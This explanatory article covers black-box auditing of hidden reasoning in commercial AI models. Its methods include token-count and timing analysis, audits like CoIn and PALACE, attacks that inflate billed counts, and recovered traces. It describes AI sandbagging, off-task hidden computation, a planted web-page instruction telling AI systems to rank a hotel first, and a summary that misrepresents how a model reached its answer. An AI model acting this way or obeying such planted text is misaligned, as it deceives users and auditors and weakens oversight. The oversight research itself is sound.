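# Inferring what happened inside hidden AI reasoning from outputs, timing and token counts

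## What a provider hides and what an outside auditor still sees

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it writes an answer. The leading commercial models now do this, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is often many times longer than the answer. Customers pay for the whole trace but receive only the answer, a summary of the trace if they ask for one, and some figures about the request.

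This matters to anyone outside the provider who has to vouch for such a model, whether a company that has built it into a product or an independent tester. If the model spent part of its hidden reasoning on something unrelated to the request, deliberately underperformed, or pursued a goal the user never set, the auditor would have to infer this from the answer and its metadata (token counts, timestamps, the model's name, the cost and a record of any tool use).

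### How a trace comes about

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. A reasoning model generates text the same way, but it has learned in training to write out its working before the answer. In the working, it restates the problem, tries approaches and drops the ones that fail. A marker separates the working from the answer.

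Write x for the prompt, r for the trace and a for the answer. The probability of the whole output is then

P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

so the answer depends on the trace as well as on the prompt. An outsider sees only a, and for an outsider the relevant quantity is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every trace the model might have written. Most of the auditor's trouble sits in that sum, because a great many different traces can end in the same answer. A token count gives the length of r. That eliminates all traces of other lengths and still leaves an astronomical number.

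In practice, a model doesn't always finish its reasoning trace before it starts writing visible text. According to OpenAI, its recent models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and can reason between tool calls (steps where the model runs a search or a program). From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI's models also read the available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, and Anthropic's current models keep theirs too. In a long conversation, x therefore contains text that the auditor cannot read.

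OpenAI says reasoning traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, describes a background mode in which Gemini 4 can reason and write for up to about a million tokens. Customers can usually choose an effort level, but the length within that level depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that nobody can switch off reasoning on these two models. It adds that a line in the prompt asking for less deliberation did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above.

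### Why providers withhold it

Providers hide reasoning traces mainly because a rival that collects enough of them can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI describes several of its restrictions on reasoning data as safeguards against this. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, add that traces could help attackers get around a model's safety training, and that hiding the internals lets a provider change models or tools without disrupting its customers. They also note that raw traces are verbose and full of false starts.

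That last reason is the weakest, since a provider could hide the messy reasoning by default and let customers choose to see it. None of the three offers that option. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns the raw trace and that one purpose of showing summaries instead is to prevent misuse. Anthropic's newer models may also refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

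A trace can also expose private information, because it can repeat things the model has read in confidence, such as the instructions a company wrote for its own chatbot. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a 2026 post by a cryptographer, shows a social security number from one session's hidden reasoning turning up in a session on a different account. In August 2026, researchers recovered hidden traces from the encrypted data that all three providers return. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reports that the attacks stopped working after the researchers disclosed them. Even an auditor with the full trace would have to interpret sentences like "Need maybe not need," which appears in a recovered GPT-5.5 trace about styling a web page.

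### One response, field by field

Software reaches these models through an API, a programming interface that takes a request and sends back a structured record. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, printed such a record from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of that year, which had solved a word problem about the speed of a ship. These are the entries that matter to an auditor:

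| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | o4-mini-2025-04-16 |
| Created | 1749194043 (6 June 2025, 07:14 UTC) |
| Finish reason | stop |
| Prompt tokens | 130 |
| Completion tokens | 2,950 |
| of which reasoning tokens | 2,624 |
| Total tokens | 3,080 |

Subtracting the reasoning tokens from the completion tokens leaves 326 for the answer, or 11% of what the model wrote. This can slightly overstate the visible text, because OpenAI also counts some invisible formatting tokens as output. The ratio of about eight hidden tokens to each visible one is modest compared with the averages Sun and colleagues measured, which were about 25 to 1 for o4-mini and 46 to 1 for o3-mini.

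The customer pays the output rate for all 2,950 tokens. At the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, a response with these counts would cost 11.8 cents, including 10.5 cents for text the customer never sees. Wang and colleagues cite a run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. A customer can even pay for reasoning and get no answer, if the model reaches its output limit before it finishes the trace. All of these figures are the provider's own, and whether the provider reports them honestly is a separate problem.

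The "created" field records only one timestamp, in whole seconds, so an auditor who wants to know how long the model worked has to time it from the customer's end.

An auditor needs the model name to compare responses, and a dated version makes it possible to identify which earlier responses are comparable. Recorded settings can be out of date. On OpenAI's newer models, a customer can change the effort level in the middle of a conversation, but the effort field in the response still shows the level from the original request. An auditor who trusted that field could mistake a legitimate jump in reasoning for a suspicious one.

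The o4-mini record has no summary and no encrypted reasoning block, both of which today's interfaces can return. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, describes an intention to be brief and perhaps add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer that follows is one plain sentence with no such hint. Anthropic states that a different model writes its summaries and that the model doing the reasoning never receives them. A summary is therefore a second-hand account that can give an auditor a lead, but what it leaves out proves very little about the reasoning.

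An encrypted block is a copy of the full reasoning, scrambled so that only the provider can read it. Providers send it because they do not always keep the conversation on their own servers. The customer's software returns the block with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. An auditor can still see the block's size, which *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports increases with the amount of reasoning. In its experiments, long and short hidden calculations led to the same visible answer, and the author could tell them apart by block size, token count or response time. Each of these is a side channel, an unintended source of information about a computation. The author had arranged for the two calculations to differ greatly in length, and an auditor cannot count on such a large difference.

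By late 2026 the three providers had settled on much the same arrangement:

| | OpenAI (GPT-6.2) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | Google (Gemini 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Never | Never | Never |
| Summary | On request | On request | On request |
| Encrypted reasoning | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | With every block of reasoning | With every block of reasoning |
| Token count | Reasoning counted inside output | Reasoning counted inside output | Reasoning counted apart from output |
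| Price | Output rate for the full trace | Output rate for the full trace | Charge for the full trace plus the answer |

The figures in the row on token counts aren't directly comparable across providers, because a provider's output count may or may not include reasoning. A sample in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of its guide, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, leaving about 162 for the answer. Google's sample lists 297 thought tokens separately from its 171 output tokens, which are all part of the answer.

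Defaults have also moved towards showing less. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) release notes introduced an option to return reasoning blocks without their text, at the same price. Anthropic has since made this the default on its newer models. Sometimes a field is missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of a small Gemini model complains that responses to bulk jobs arrived without the count of thinking tokens. Each response still carried the encrypted signature that accompanies reasoning, so the missing count does not mean that the model used no thinking tokens.

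### How much access an auditor has

An ordinary customer can send any prompt, as often as the budget allows, and keep what comes back. The customer therefore has the advantage of designing the test. However, Anthropic's current models reject changes to the settings that control randomness, so a customer cannot ask for a repeatable run and has to send the same request many times to see how much the results vary.

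A customer who keeps logs also has a record of past requests and responses, tool calls, token counts, and timings from the customer's own clock. These records are useful for reconstructing an incident because new test prompts may not reproduce it, particularly if the provider has since replaced the model.

Some evaluators have more access than this under an agreement with the provider. An evaluator who can read the reasoning traces can look for off-task work directly, although a trace may not be a complete or accurate account of the computation behind it. An evaluator with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also examine its internal activity. An evaluator allowed to train the model further can sometimes bring out an ability that the model was not showing.

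From here on, "outside auditor" means a customer, with or without logs. Such an auditor can run only black-box tests, which are tests that need just inputs, outputs and metadata. Results from evaluators with deeper access are still useful, because they are often the only way to learn whether a black-box test got the right answer.

### The three suspicions

Off-task work is computation during a request that does not serve the user's task. For example, a model asked to put 40 dates into a standard format might do so correctly but also spend 6,000 tokens of its trace on a chess problem. The answer would not reveal the chess, so an auditor would have to look for a higher token count, a longer wait, a bigger encrypted block, or a tool call unrelated to dates. An increase would also have to exceed ordinary variation to be noticeable, and Sun and colleagues note that even identical prompts can produce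 different numbers of reasoning tokens. Two hundred extra tokens would probably be too few to detect. If the chess replaced useful reasoning, the total might not rise at all, and the only sign of it would be a worse answer.

Sandbagging is deliberate or trained underperformance on an evaluation by a model that can do better. For example, a model might answer 20 of 50 chemistry questions correctly when they are labeled as a safety evaluation, but 44 when the same questions are scattered through an ordinary study session. A tester could learn little from either score alone, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like one made in ignorance. Sandbagging is detectable only if the model's performance changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as the heading, or if its mistakes form a pattern that ignorance would not produce.

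An injected goal is an aim the user did not set, planted through text the model reads. For example, a user asks for a comparison of three hotels, and one hotel's web page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, telling AI systems to rank that hotel first. To infer an injected goal, an auditor needs evidence that the output is biased when the planted text is present and not when it is removed. An auditor with logs can test for this by running the request again without the page. However, a search of the logs may not find the planted text, because the model also reads encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, and the text may be there. The research Willison describes found that models were much more likely to follow instructions that had got into their own reasoning.

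A model can learn a goal in training, such as recommending one company's software even where a competitor's suits the user better. In that case, there is no text to remove. A single recommendation could be an honest judgement, so an auditor needs to find a lean in the same direction over many requests and compare it with a baseline, such as an otherwise similar model or questions in which that company has no stake.

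Each of these tests compares two sets of records, so it can't detect hidden conduct that doesn't make them differ. Some computation produces no written tokens.

### Measuring a detector

Every detector of hidden conduct makes mistakes, so researchers need to measure how often it misses hidden conduct and how often it flags innocent responses. This requires cases where they know the truth, which they often get from a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. In an invented example, 20 of 100 responses contain off-task work and the other 80 are innocent. The detector compares each response's token count with the usual count for similar requests.

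| Token count against the usual | Off-task work | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times | 10 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 3 times | 5 | 6 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 5 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

If the auditor flags everything at or above 1.5 times the usual count, it catches 15 of the 20 real cases, a recall of 75%, and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. Flagging only the top row would lower the false-positive rate to 2.5%, but recall would drop to 50%. A recall figure is nearly useless without its false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every response has perfect recall.

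AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the detector's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty response scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The guilty response scores higher in 1,140 of them and ties in 410, so the AUC is (1,140 + 205) / 1,600, or 0.84. Although that is a respectable score, this detector misses half the real cases when the auditor allows very few false alarms.

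The likelihood ratio measures, for a single case, how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. A flag at the 1.5 threshold has a ratio of 75% to 10%, or 7.5. A count in the top row is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 50% to 2.5%, or 20. A count in the bottom row has a ratio of 25% to 90%, or about 0.28, which is modest evidence of innocence.

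None of these figures is the probability that a flagged response contains off-task work. In the table, that probability is about 65% (15 of 23 flagged responses), but it is that high only because a fifth of the whole sample contained off-task work.

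## Checking whether the reported token count is true

The 2,624 reasoning tokens in the o4-mini record are OpenAI's own figure. A customer can recount the answer's 326 tokens, at least roughly, by running the visible text through the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. They can also confirm that 130 and 2,950 add up to 3,080. Neither check verifies the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which make up 85% of the total.

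Most research on false token counts treats them as a billing problem, because a provider that charges by the token gains from a higher count. Sun and colleagues call this risk quantity inflation. An auditor looking for hidden conduct mostly compares one count with another, so errors that vary between requests do more damage than large but uniform ones. If a provider multiplied every count by 1.2, the ratio between a suspicious request and the usual count would stay the same. If it added 60% to one request in ten, most of those requests would cross the 1.5 threshold in the invented example above and look like off-task work. A provider that wanted to conceal off-task work would report too few tokens, which would cost it money, and the billing research hardly considers that case.

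There is evidence of misreporting among resellers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, measured ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. They counted tokens themselves, applied each gateway's published prices and compared the result with the charge:

expected cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

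Cached tokens are input that the service has processed before and usually charges less for. Some gateways deviated from their announced prices, and some silently substituted one model for another. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites billing deviations of up to 62.8% in audits of gateways. The formula can't expose a false reasoning count, because the output figure includes the hidden tokens. Still, these findings give an auditor good reason to buy directly from the company that makes the model, since a gateway is one more party that can alter the model, the count and the timing.

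### Committing to a trace without showing it

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a provider to support its reported token count while keeping the trace secret. The provider splits the trace into blocks of, say, 256 tokens, then runs every token and every block through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflect its meaning. The auditor chooses the embedding model so that the provider can't pick one that works in its favor. Each token's fingerprint combines the numbers for the token with the numbers for its block.

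The provider then puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short string that nobody can feasibly obtain from a different input. It hashes these strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single string, the root, remains. It sends the root to the auditor. From then on, the provider can't change a token without changing the root.

The 2,624-token trace would have 11 blocks. The number of entries at the base of the tree must be a power of two, so the provider would pad it to 4,096, which gives 12 levels of hashing. To check one token, the auditor would request its fingerprint and 12 neighboring hashes, recompute the root and see whether it matched. By default, the auditor starts with 30% of the blocks, about three here, and samples 10% of the tokens in each.

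A matching root proves only that the provider committed to a set of fingerprints. The provider could have padded the trace with filler, so CoIn also uses two small neural networks to check the content. One rates how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other rates how well the block fits the answer. If the scores are high enough, the audit ends. Otherwise, the auditor draws another block and repeats the check. CoIn flags a provider that is still failing when the blocks run out, and the customer can then demand the original reasoning.

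CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated traces when they had three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when the provider fabricated 10% of the tokens. Its network that compares blocks with answers also wrongly rejected about 12% of honest samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks rejected about 17%. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model the cases their network had misjudged, it too classified 36.7% of the genuine blocks as fabricated, which suggests that some real reasoning has little to do with the answer it leads to.

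CoIn is unusual in examining the content of a trace, so a block about chess should score badly against an answer about dates. A trace containing such a block would probably still pass, because the auditor keeps drawing blocks until it does, and the rest of the trace would be fine.

Providers that hide their traces to prevent distillation may also object to how much CoIn reveals. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider exposed 38% of the blocks on average, as embeddings plus a few tokens. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from these and recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

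### Predicting the length from the prompt and answer

Wang and colleagues built PALACE, an audit that predicts the length of the hidden trace from the prompt and the answer, then compares the prediction with the reported count. It needs nothing else from the provider at the time of the request.

The provider first has to release a sample of its model's prompts, traces and answers. The auditor uses such data to train a small language model, with one to three billion parameters, to estimate trace length. Further training, done separately for each subject area, rewards every estimate according to how close it comes:

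reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted − true| / true)

An estimate 20% off earns 0.8, and one at least double the true length earns nothing. During an audit, a classifier identifies the prompt's subject and loads the matching version of the model. PALACE flags the response if the reported count is too far from the estimate.

Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 33% of the true count. For the ship problem, anything from about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens would qualify. Even with that margin, the version built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave correct estimates for only 63.8% of math problems, 59.7% of medical questions and 58.4% of coding tasks, though it reached 88.4% on general questions. All the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. Anyone can read the reasoning of both, so the accuracy on a commercial model that hides its reasoning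 is unknown.

Errors on individual responses partly cancel out over many requests. The same version's total for each subject was off by between 5% and 17%. But an accurate total doesn't mean the individual predictions are accurate. A much cruder predictor, which used only the lengths of the prompt and answer, came within about 2% of the total for math but got only 27% of the individual problems right. It could do this by learning little more than the average length. Such a predictor might be good enough to check an annual bill, but it wouldn't help find a single request where a model did something odd.

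### Testing the count when the text is visible

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) examines a narrower problem that remains even when the customer can read everything the model wrote. The same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens. If a model writes "Morocco" as one token, a provider could bill it as three ("Mor", "oc" and "co").

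Their auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities. The auditor sends a prompt, receives the text and the reported tokens, and samples different ways in which the model could have produced exactly that text. This gives an estimate of how many tokens the model uses for it on average. The evidence from response i is the difference between the reported count and the estimate, Eᵢ, which feeds a running score:

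M₀ = 1, and Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

The weight λ determines how strongly each response moves the score. The auditor flags the provider once M exceeds 1/α, which is 20 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation.

If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so the score M is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. If λ is small enough to keep M from going negative, the chance that an honest provider's score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the audit runs. The auditor can therefore check after every response and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In an ordinary significance test, repeated checking would raise the false-positive rate.

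For a small Llama model, the weight was 0.07. If every response overstated the count by exactly three tokens, the score would grow by 21% with each response and pass 20 at the 16th. With one extra token per response, it would take 45 responses. Real responses vary more than this, but in simulations the audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 responses. It flagged no honest provider in 150 trials on each of three models.

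This guarantee is much stronger than CoIn or PALACE can give, but it applies to a much easier case, in which the auditor can read the reasoning trace and obtain the model's probabilities. An outside auditor of a leading commercial model can do neither. The test also checks only for overstatement, so it would not flag a provider that reported too few tokens.

### What got past the audits

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider and tried to inflate the reported token counts under all three audits.

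| Audit | What it checks | What it leaves unproved | Inflation that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether blocks of the trace fit the answer | That the model generated those blocks | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | How many tokens the model used | 247% on average |
| Martingale test | Whether counts are right overall | That any single count is right | 50.85% in total |

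Average inflation ranged from 537% to 1,469% across eight variants of the attack on CoIn. At the highest average, a user who owed $100 for reasoning would be billed about $1,569. When the auditor added a simple extra check, the highest average fell only to 985%. The traces were fairly short, at two to seven blocks, and shorter traces generally allowed more inflation.

The result for PALACE depends on who supplies the training data. The 247% figure comes from a test in which the provider had tampered with its sample before the auditor trained on it. Without tampering, Hoque and colleagues could still raise the predictions by about 30% on average, which is nearly the whole margin within which PALACE counts an estimate as correct. Independent training data would therefore prevent the worst inflation, but a provider could still overcharge by enough to make it worthwhile.

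The martingale test was the most robust, but it still missed a net overcharge of 50.85% across 1,000 requests in which the auditor could read the full trace. Hoque and colleagues also found that its estimates were too high on reasoning text, which makes the test less sensitive. Artola Velasco and colleagues had proved that the estimate is correct on average. Both findings could be true, because an estimate can be slightly too high in most samples and far too low in a few.

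Hoque and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what an audit checks and what the auditor wants to know. The gap is wide in CoIn because its root ties the provider to a particular trace, but the provider can commit to a trace that no model produced. Hoque and colleagues also describe a "trust paradox", in which every audit has to rely on some evidence, and these audits rely on the evidence that a dishonest provider has the most reason to falsify.

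In CoIn, the auditor can make cheating harder by choosing the scoring network only after the provider has committed to a trace, so the provider can't tailor the trace to that network. This cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Such measures don't rule out cheating, because a plausible block doesn't prove that the computation took place.

The people who ran these laboratory tests knew exactly how each audit worked. The tests show how much a determined provider could overcharge without being caught, but they are not evidence that any provider does so.

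### Billed counts against recovered traces

The best evidence on whether the large providers report token counts honestly comes from a security flaw. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues used it to recover hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, then compared the length of the recovered text with the billed counts on 120 programming problems per model. The median ratio of recovered to billed tokens was 1.00 at all three providers, according to a summary by Beurer-Kellner (2026), a co-author at the security company Snyk. Between 82% and 89% of the traces were within 5% of the billed length.

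Panfilov and colleagues assumed that the reported token counts were exact and used them to check that they had recovered the traces in full. Either an incomplete recovery or an inflated bill would push the ratio of recovered to billed tokens below one. If a provider charged for 1,500 tokens on a 1,000-token trace, for example, a full recovery would give a ratio of about 0.67. The median of 1.00 is therefore evidence against both, unless the recovery process invented just enough text to make up the difference, which is hard to believe across three companies.

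However, the check is not fully independent, because the researchers measured the recovered text by sending it back to the same model and reading the provider's own count. A provider would pass if it inflated all its counts equally, or if it padded the trace itself, since the padding would be part of the recovered text. The data also cover only one kind of task, on models current in July 2026. The providers have since fixed the flaw, so nobody can repeat the comparison on GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The comparison is still reasonable grounds for treating these three companies' counts as roughly true, and much better grounds than any of the audits has produced.

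The summaries did less well in the comparison. The recovered traces were about five times as long as the summaries customers see, and some summaries were misleading. On a geometry problem from a 2025 math competition, the summary for Claude Opus 4.8 described working through the triangles with the law of cosines. The trace began by identifying a known competition problem and stating the correct answer, 60, before any of that work. An auditor who relied on the summary would have thought the model derived an answer that it had remembered.

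The traces also contained information missing from the rest of the record. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from 6,708 sessions users had posted online. In sessions from genuine users rather than benchmark runs, they found 704 sensitive items, including passwords and the keys that give programs access to online services. Of these, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible history. The model may have drawn them from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text before posting. In either case, an auditor with complete logs of the visible conversation would not have known that the model had this information.

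### Tying the count to the computation

A more reliable audit would use evidence that the provider can't produce on its own, such as evidence from attested hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and sign a statement of which program ran there. A less demanding version of the audit runs only the token counter inside the enclave. This verifies how many tokens a piece of visible text contains, but Hoque and colleagues point out that the enclave would also sign a count for hidden reasoning that the model never generated.

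The stronger version runs the model itself inside the enclave, so the signature ties the count to a particular model's run on a particular prompt. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip. Only certain Nvidia chips support this, and a provider that uses Google's or Amazon's chips would need a costly redesign. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

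Cryptographic proofs don't need special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and later proves that this model produced a given response, which the auditor can verify without seeing the model's weights. Generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. Earlier systems also handle only whole-number arithmetic, but commercial models use rounded decimals, and their results vary slightly between runs. Guo and colleagues therefore allow for small differences. Their proof measures how far the model's calculations at each token were from those of an exact version of the model run on the same tokens.

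To limit the cost, they require proofs for only a random sample of requests. In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the audit recognizes just 1% of the dishonest responses it examines, and it never accuses an honest provider. The number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider is then

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

which is tiny for a service that handles billions of requests a day. The overhead in their tests was around 1%. If the provider cheated on only 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000. Sampling suits fraud, because a provider that rarely cheats gains little from it. It doesn't suit an investigation of one particular response, which the sample will almost certainly have missed.

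In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (November 2026) propose TokenProv, in which the provider commits to its private record of each call when the call happens but generates the proof only if someone audits it. In a test with eight calls, this reduced the delay from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds, although the provider still has to generate the proof when an audit comes. TokenProv also links the customer's authorization, the reseller's routing and the provider's receipt, so that nobody can bill one genuine call twice and leave out another.

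With signed receipts, the service ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of its normal throughput, and each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of extra processing. These figures do not include the overhead of full proofs. A signed receipt without a proof or an enclave shows who reported a count, which is useful in a dispute, but the count could still be false.

A trusted third party could also take the original trace and run the model again to check, token by token, whether it could plausibly have produced that trace. This can establish both the trace's length and its origin. Sending the same prompt again would reveal little, because the model would probably write a trace of a different length. Each check takes extra computing, and the provider has to give an outsider its weights and traces, which few companies would volunteer to do. The EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities a right to the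 source code of high-risk systems when other checks prove insufficient, as Artola Velasco and colleagues note, but ordinary customers have no such right.

The o4-mini record contains no attestation or proof. Today, a customer who wants to check the length of a trace independently can only use response time, which gives a rough estimate.

### True counts of unnecessary text

Even perfect proof of the token count would show only that the model generated that many tokens, not what they were for. Chen and colleagues studied providers that report every token accurately but secretly make the model write more. Each of their five methods raised the average output to more than ten times its normal length, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average.

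To detect services that secretly lengthen their answers, Chen and colleagues send each question twice, once unchanged and once with a added push toward a longer answer. The push makes a normal service's answer much longer. It has far less effect on a service that is already stretching its answers, because there is little room left to lengthen them. On four open models, the test had an average detection rate of 85.1%, with false-positive rates below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. A flag is not proof of fraud, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed intervention that lengthens answers, including one meant to improve them. The test also requires the customer to see all the output, so it can't be used on hidden reasoning.

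An accurate token count can reveal little about the content of the reasoning. In one trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, GPT-5 was asked to pick an obscure chemistry topic, work through it privately in depth and then reply with a single word. It replied "Ready." The trace covered reaction mechanisms, their history and a worked example, and its length matched the billed count.

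## Using response time as a second measure

A customer can time each request to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning without relying on the provider's usage report. A model generates hidden tokens one after another, just as it does visible ones, so a longer trace takes more time. At 80 tokens per second, 2,400 hidden tokens take 30 seconds.

OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide describes generating tokens as almost always the slowest step, and estimates that halving the output may cut the wait by about half. A talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2025 reported response times from tests that used a 500-token output. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, had a median response time of 4.7 seconds, while o4-mini at high effort took over 40 seconds.

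### From seconds to tokens

The elapsed time T is roughly

T ≈ D + R + (h + v) × t

where D is the network and queue delay, R is the time the model takes to read the prompt, h and v are the numbers of hidden and visible tokens, and t is the time per token. R is small for short prompts because the model reads many prompt tokens at once. Microsoft gives customers of its Azure OpenAI service a similar formula, the time to the first token plus the number of tokens times the average time between them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* describes how that company, which tests commercial models, estimates the time a task takes by dividing answer and reasoning tokens by output speed. An auditor does the same calculation in reverse:

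h ≈ (T − D − R) / t − v

In an invented example, a response takes 50 seconds, including 1 second for the delay and for reading the prompt. The model writes 72 to 88 tokens per second, and the visible answer has 400 tokens. In the remaining 49 seconds, the model could have written between 3,528 and 4,312 tokens. Subtracting the visible answer leaves roughly 3,100 to 3,900 for the trace. A reported count of 3,600 fits this range, but 9,000 doesn't, because the model would have needed to write about 192 tokens per second, more than twice its top speed in the calibration.

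The estimate could be off by about 400 tokens in either direction, so timing wouldn't reveal 200 tokens of off-task work, which would add only 2.5 seconds.

### Calibrating the clock

The auditor can find the overhead and the speed by sending requests that produce outputs of known length. If 200 tokens take 3.5 seconds and 1,000 tokens take 13.5 seconds, the extra 800 tokens took 10 seconds. That gives a speed of 80 tokens per second and an overhead of 1 second. Real response times vary even for outputs of the same length, so the auditor needs many requests at each length.

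*Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) shows a simple way to measure response time. The researchers started a timer just before sending each request, then noted when the first token arrived and when the response ended. They discarded a warm-up request and capped answers at 100 tokens. They also varied the prompt from 512 to about 131,000 tokens, which shows how much time is spent processing the prompt. However, they timed each prompt length only once, which is not enough for a service shared with other customers.

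Outputs of known length are hard to get from models such as Claude Fable 5.2, where nobody can switch the reasoning off. The auditor could calibrate the model's speed with the provider's reported token counts, but would then miss a uniform error in them. If every count were 20% too high, the model would seem to write 96 tokens per second instead of 80, and the counts would still match the response times.

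Streaming offers a way around this, because the provider sends the answer in pieces as the model writes it and the auditor can see when the visible text begins. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* calls this the time to first answer token, and for a reasoning model it includes the time spent reasoning. Suppose the first visible token in the invented example arrives after 45 seconds and the last after 50. The model wrote 400 visible tokens in 5 seconds, or 80 per second. If it wrote the hidden tokens at the same speed, the 44 seconds of reasoning produced about 3,520 tokens.

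This method measures the model's writing speed within the response, using text the auditor can count. It assumes the provider sends text as fast as the model writes it. If a model alternates between reasoning and visible text, the auditor has to time every pause, not just the first.

### What spoils the estimate

Token counts and response times correlate almost perfectly on a machine that nobody else is using. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured a correlation of at least 0.987 for four open models on a local machine, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Token count therefore accounted for at least 97% of the variation in time (the correlation squared) on the local machine, but only about 14% for GPT-4o.

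That comparison probably understates how well timing would work for long traces. The GPT-4o tests used short explanations, and a one-second delay matters much less when the model writes for 50 seconds. But time per token varied by more than a factor of two, even without extreme outliers, while network delay varied by only about 30%. If the speed in the invented example could be anywhere from 60 to 120 tokens per second, the estimate would widen to between about 2,500 and 5,500 hidden tokens, so a reported 9,000 would still be too many.

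Much of this variation comes from customers sharing servers. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and a fuller batch usually means a longer wait for each token. Requests may also have to queue. *FairBatching* (2025) divides the time to the first token into queueing time and the time to read the prompt, but a customer can't tell how long each took. At 80 tokens per second, a 10-second queue would look like 800 hidden tokens.

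Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie reduced the problem by sending test requests every minute and using the median of the latest five measurements. This improved their results by 6% on one of the five days they tested, but made little difference when the load was steady. An auditor also needs to know how often an innocent response is very slow, which an average doesn't show. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, recommends publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of response time for this kind of comparison.

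Paying more can make response times steadier. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times at the hosting company Together AI varied less on dedicated hardware than on shared hardware. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* says that Fast mode's speed is more consistent, even at peak times. But Fast mode also runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *priority processing* guide. At 2.5 times the calibrated speed, the model in the invented example could have written 9,400 hidden tokens in the same 49 seconds, so the 9,000 that seemed impossible would be ordinary. The auditor therefore has to calibrate on the same service tier as the request.

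Generation speed also depends on the content of the text. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one step. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that predictable text comes out faster because the main model accepts more of the guesses. A tidy final answer may therefore come out faster than the hidden reasoning, in which case an auditor who used the answer's speed would overestimate the length of the reasoning trace. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each new token takes longer to generate as the text before it grows, so calibrating on short requests can overestimate the model's speed.

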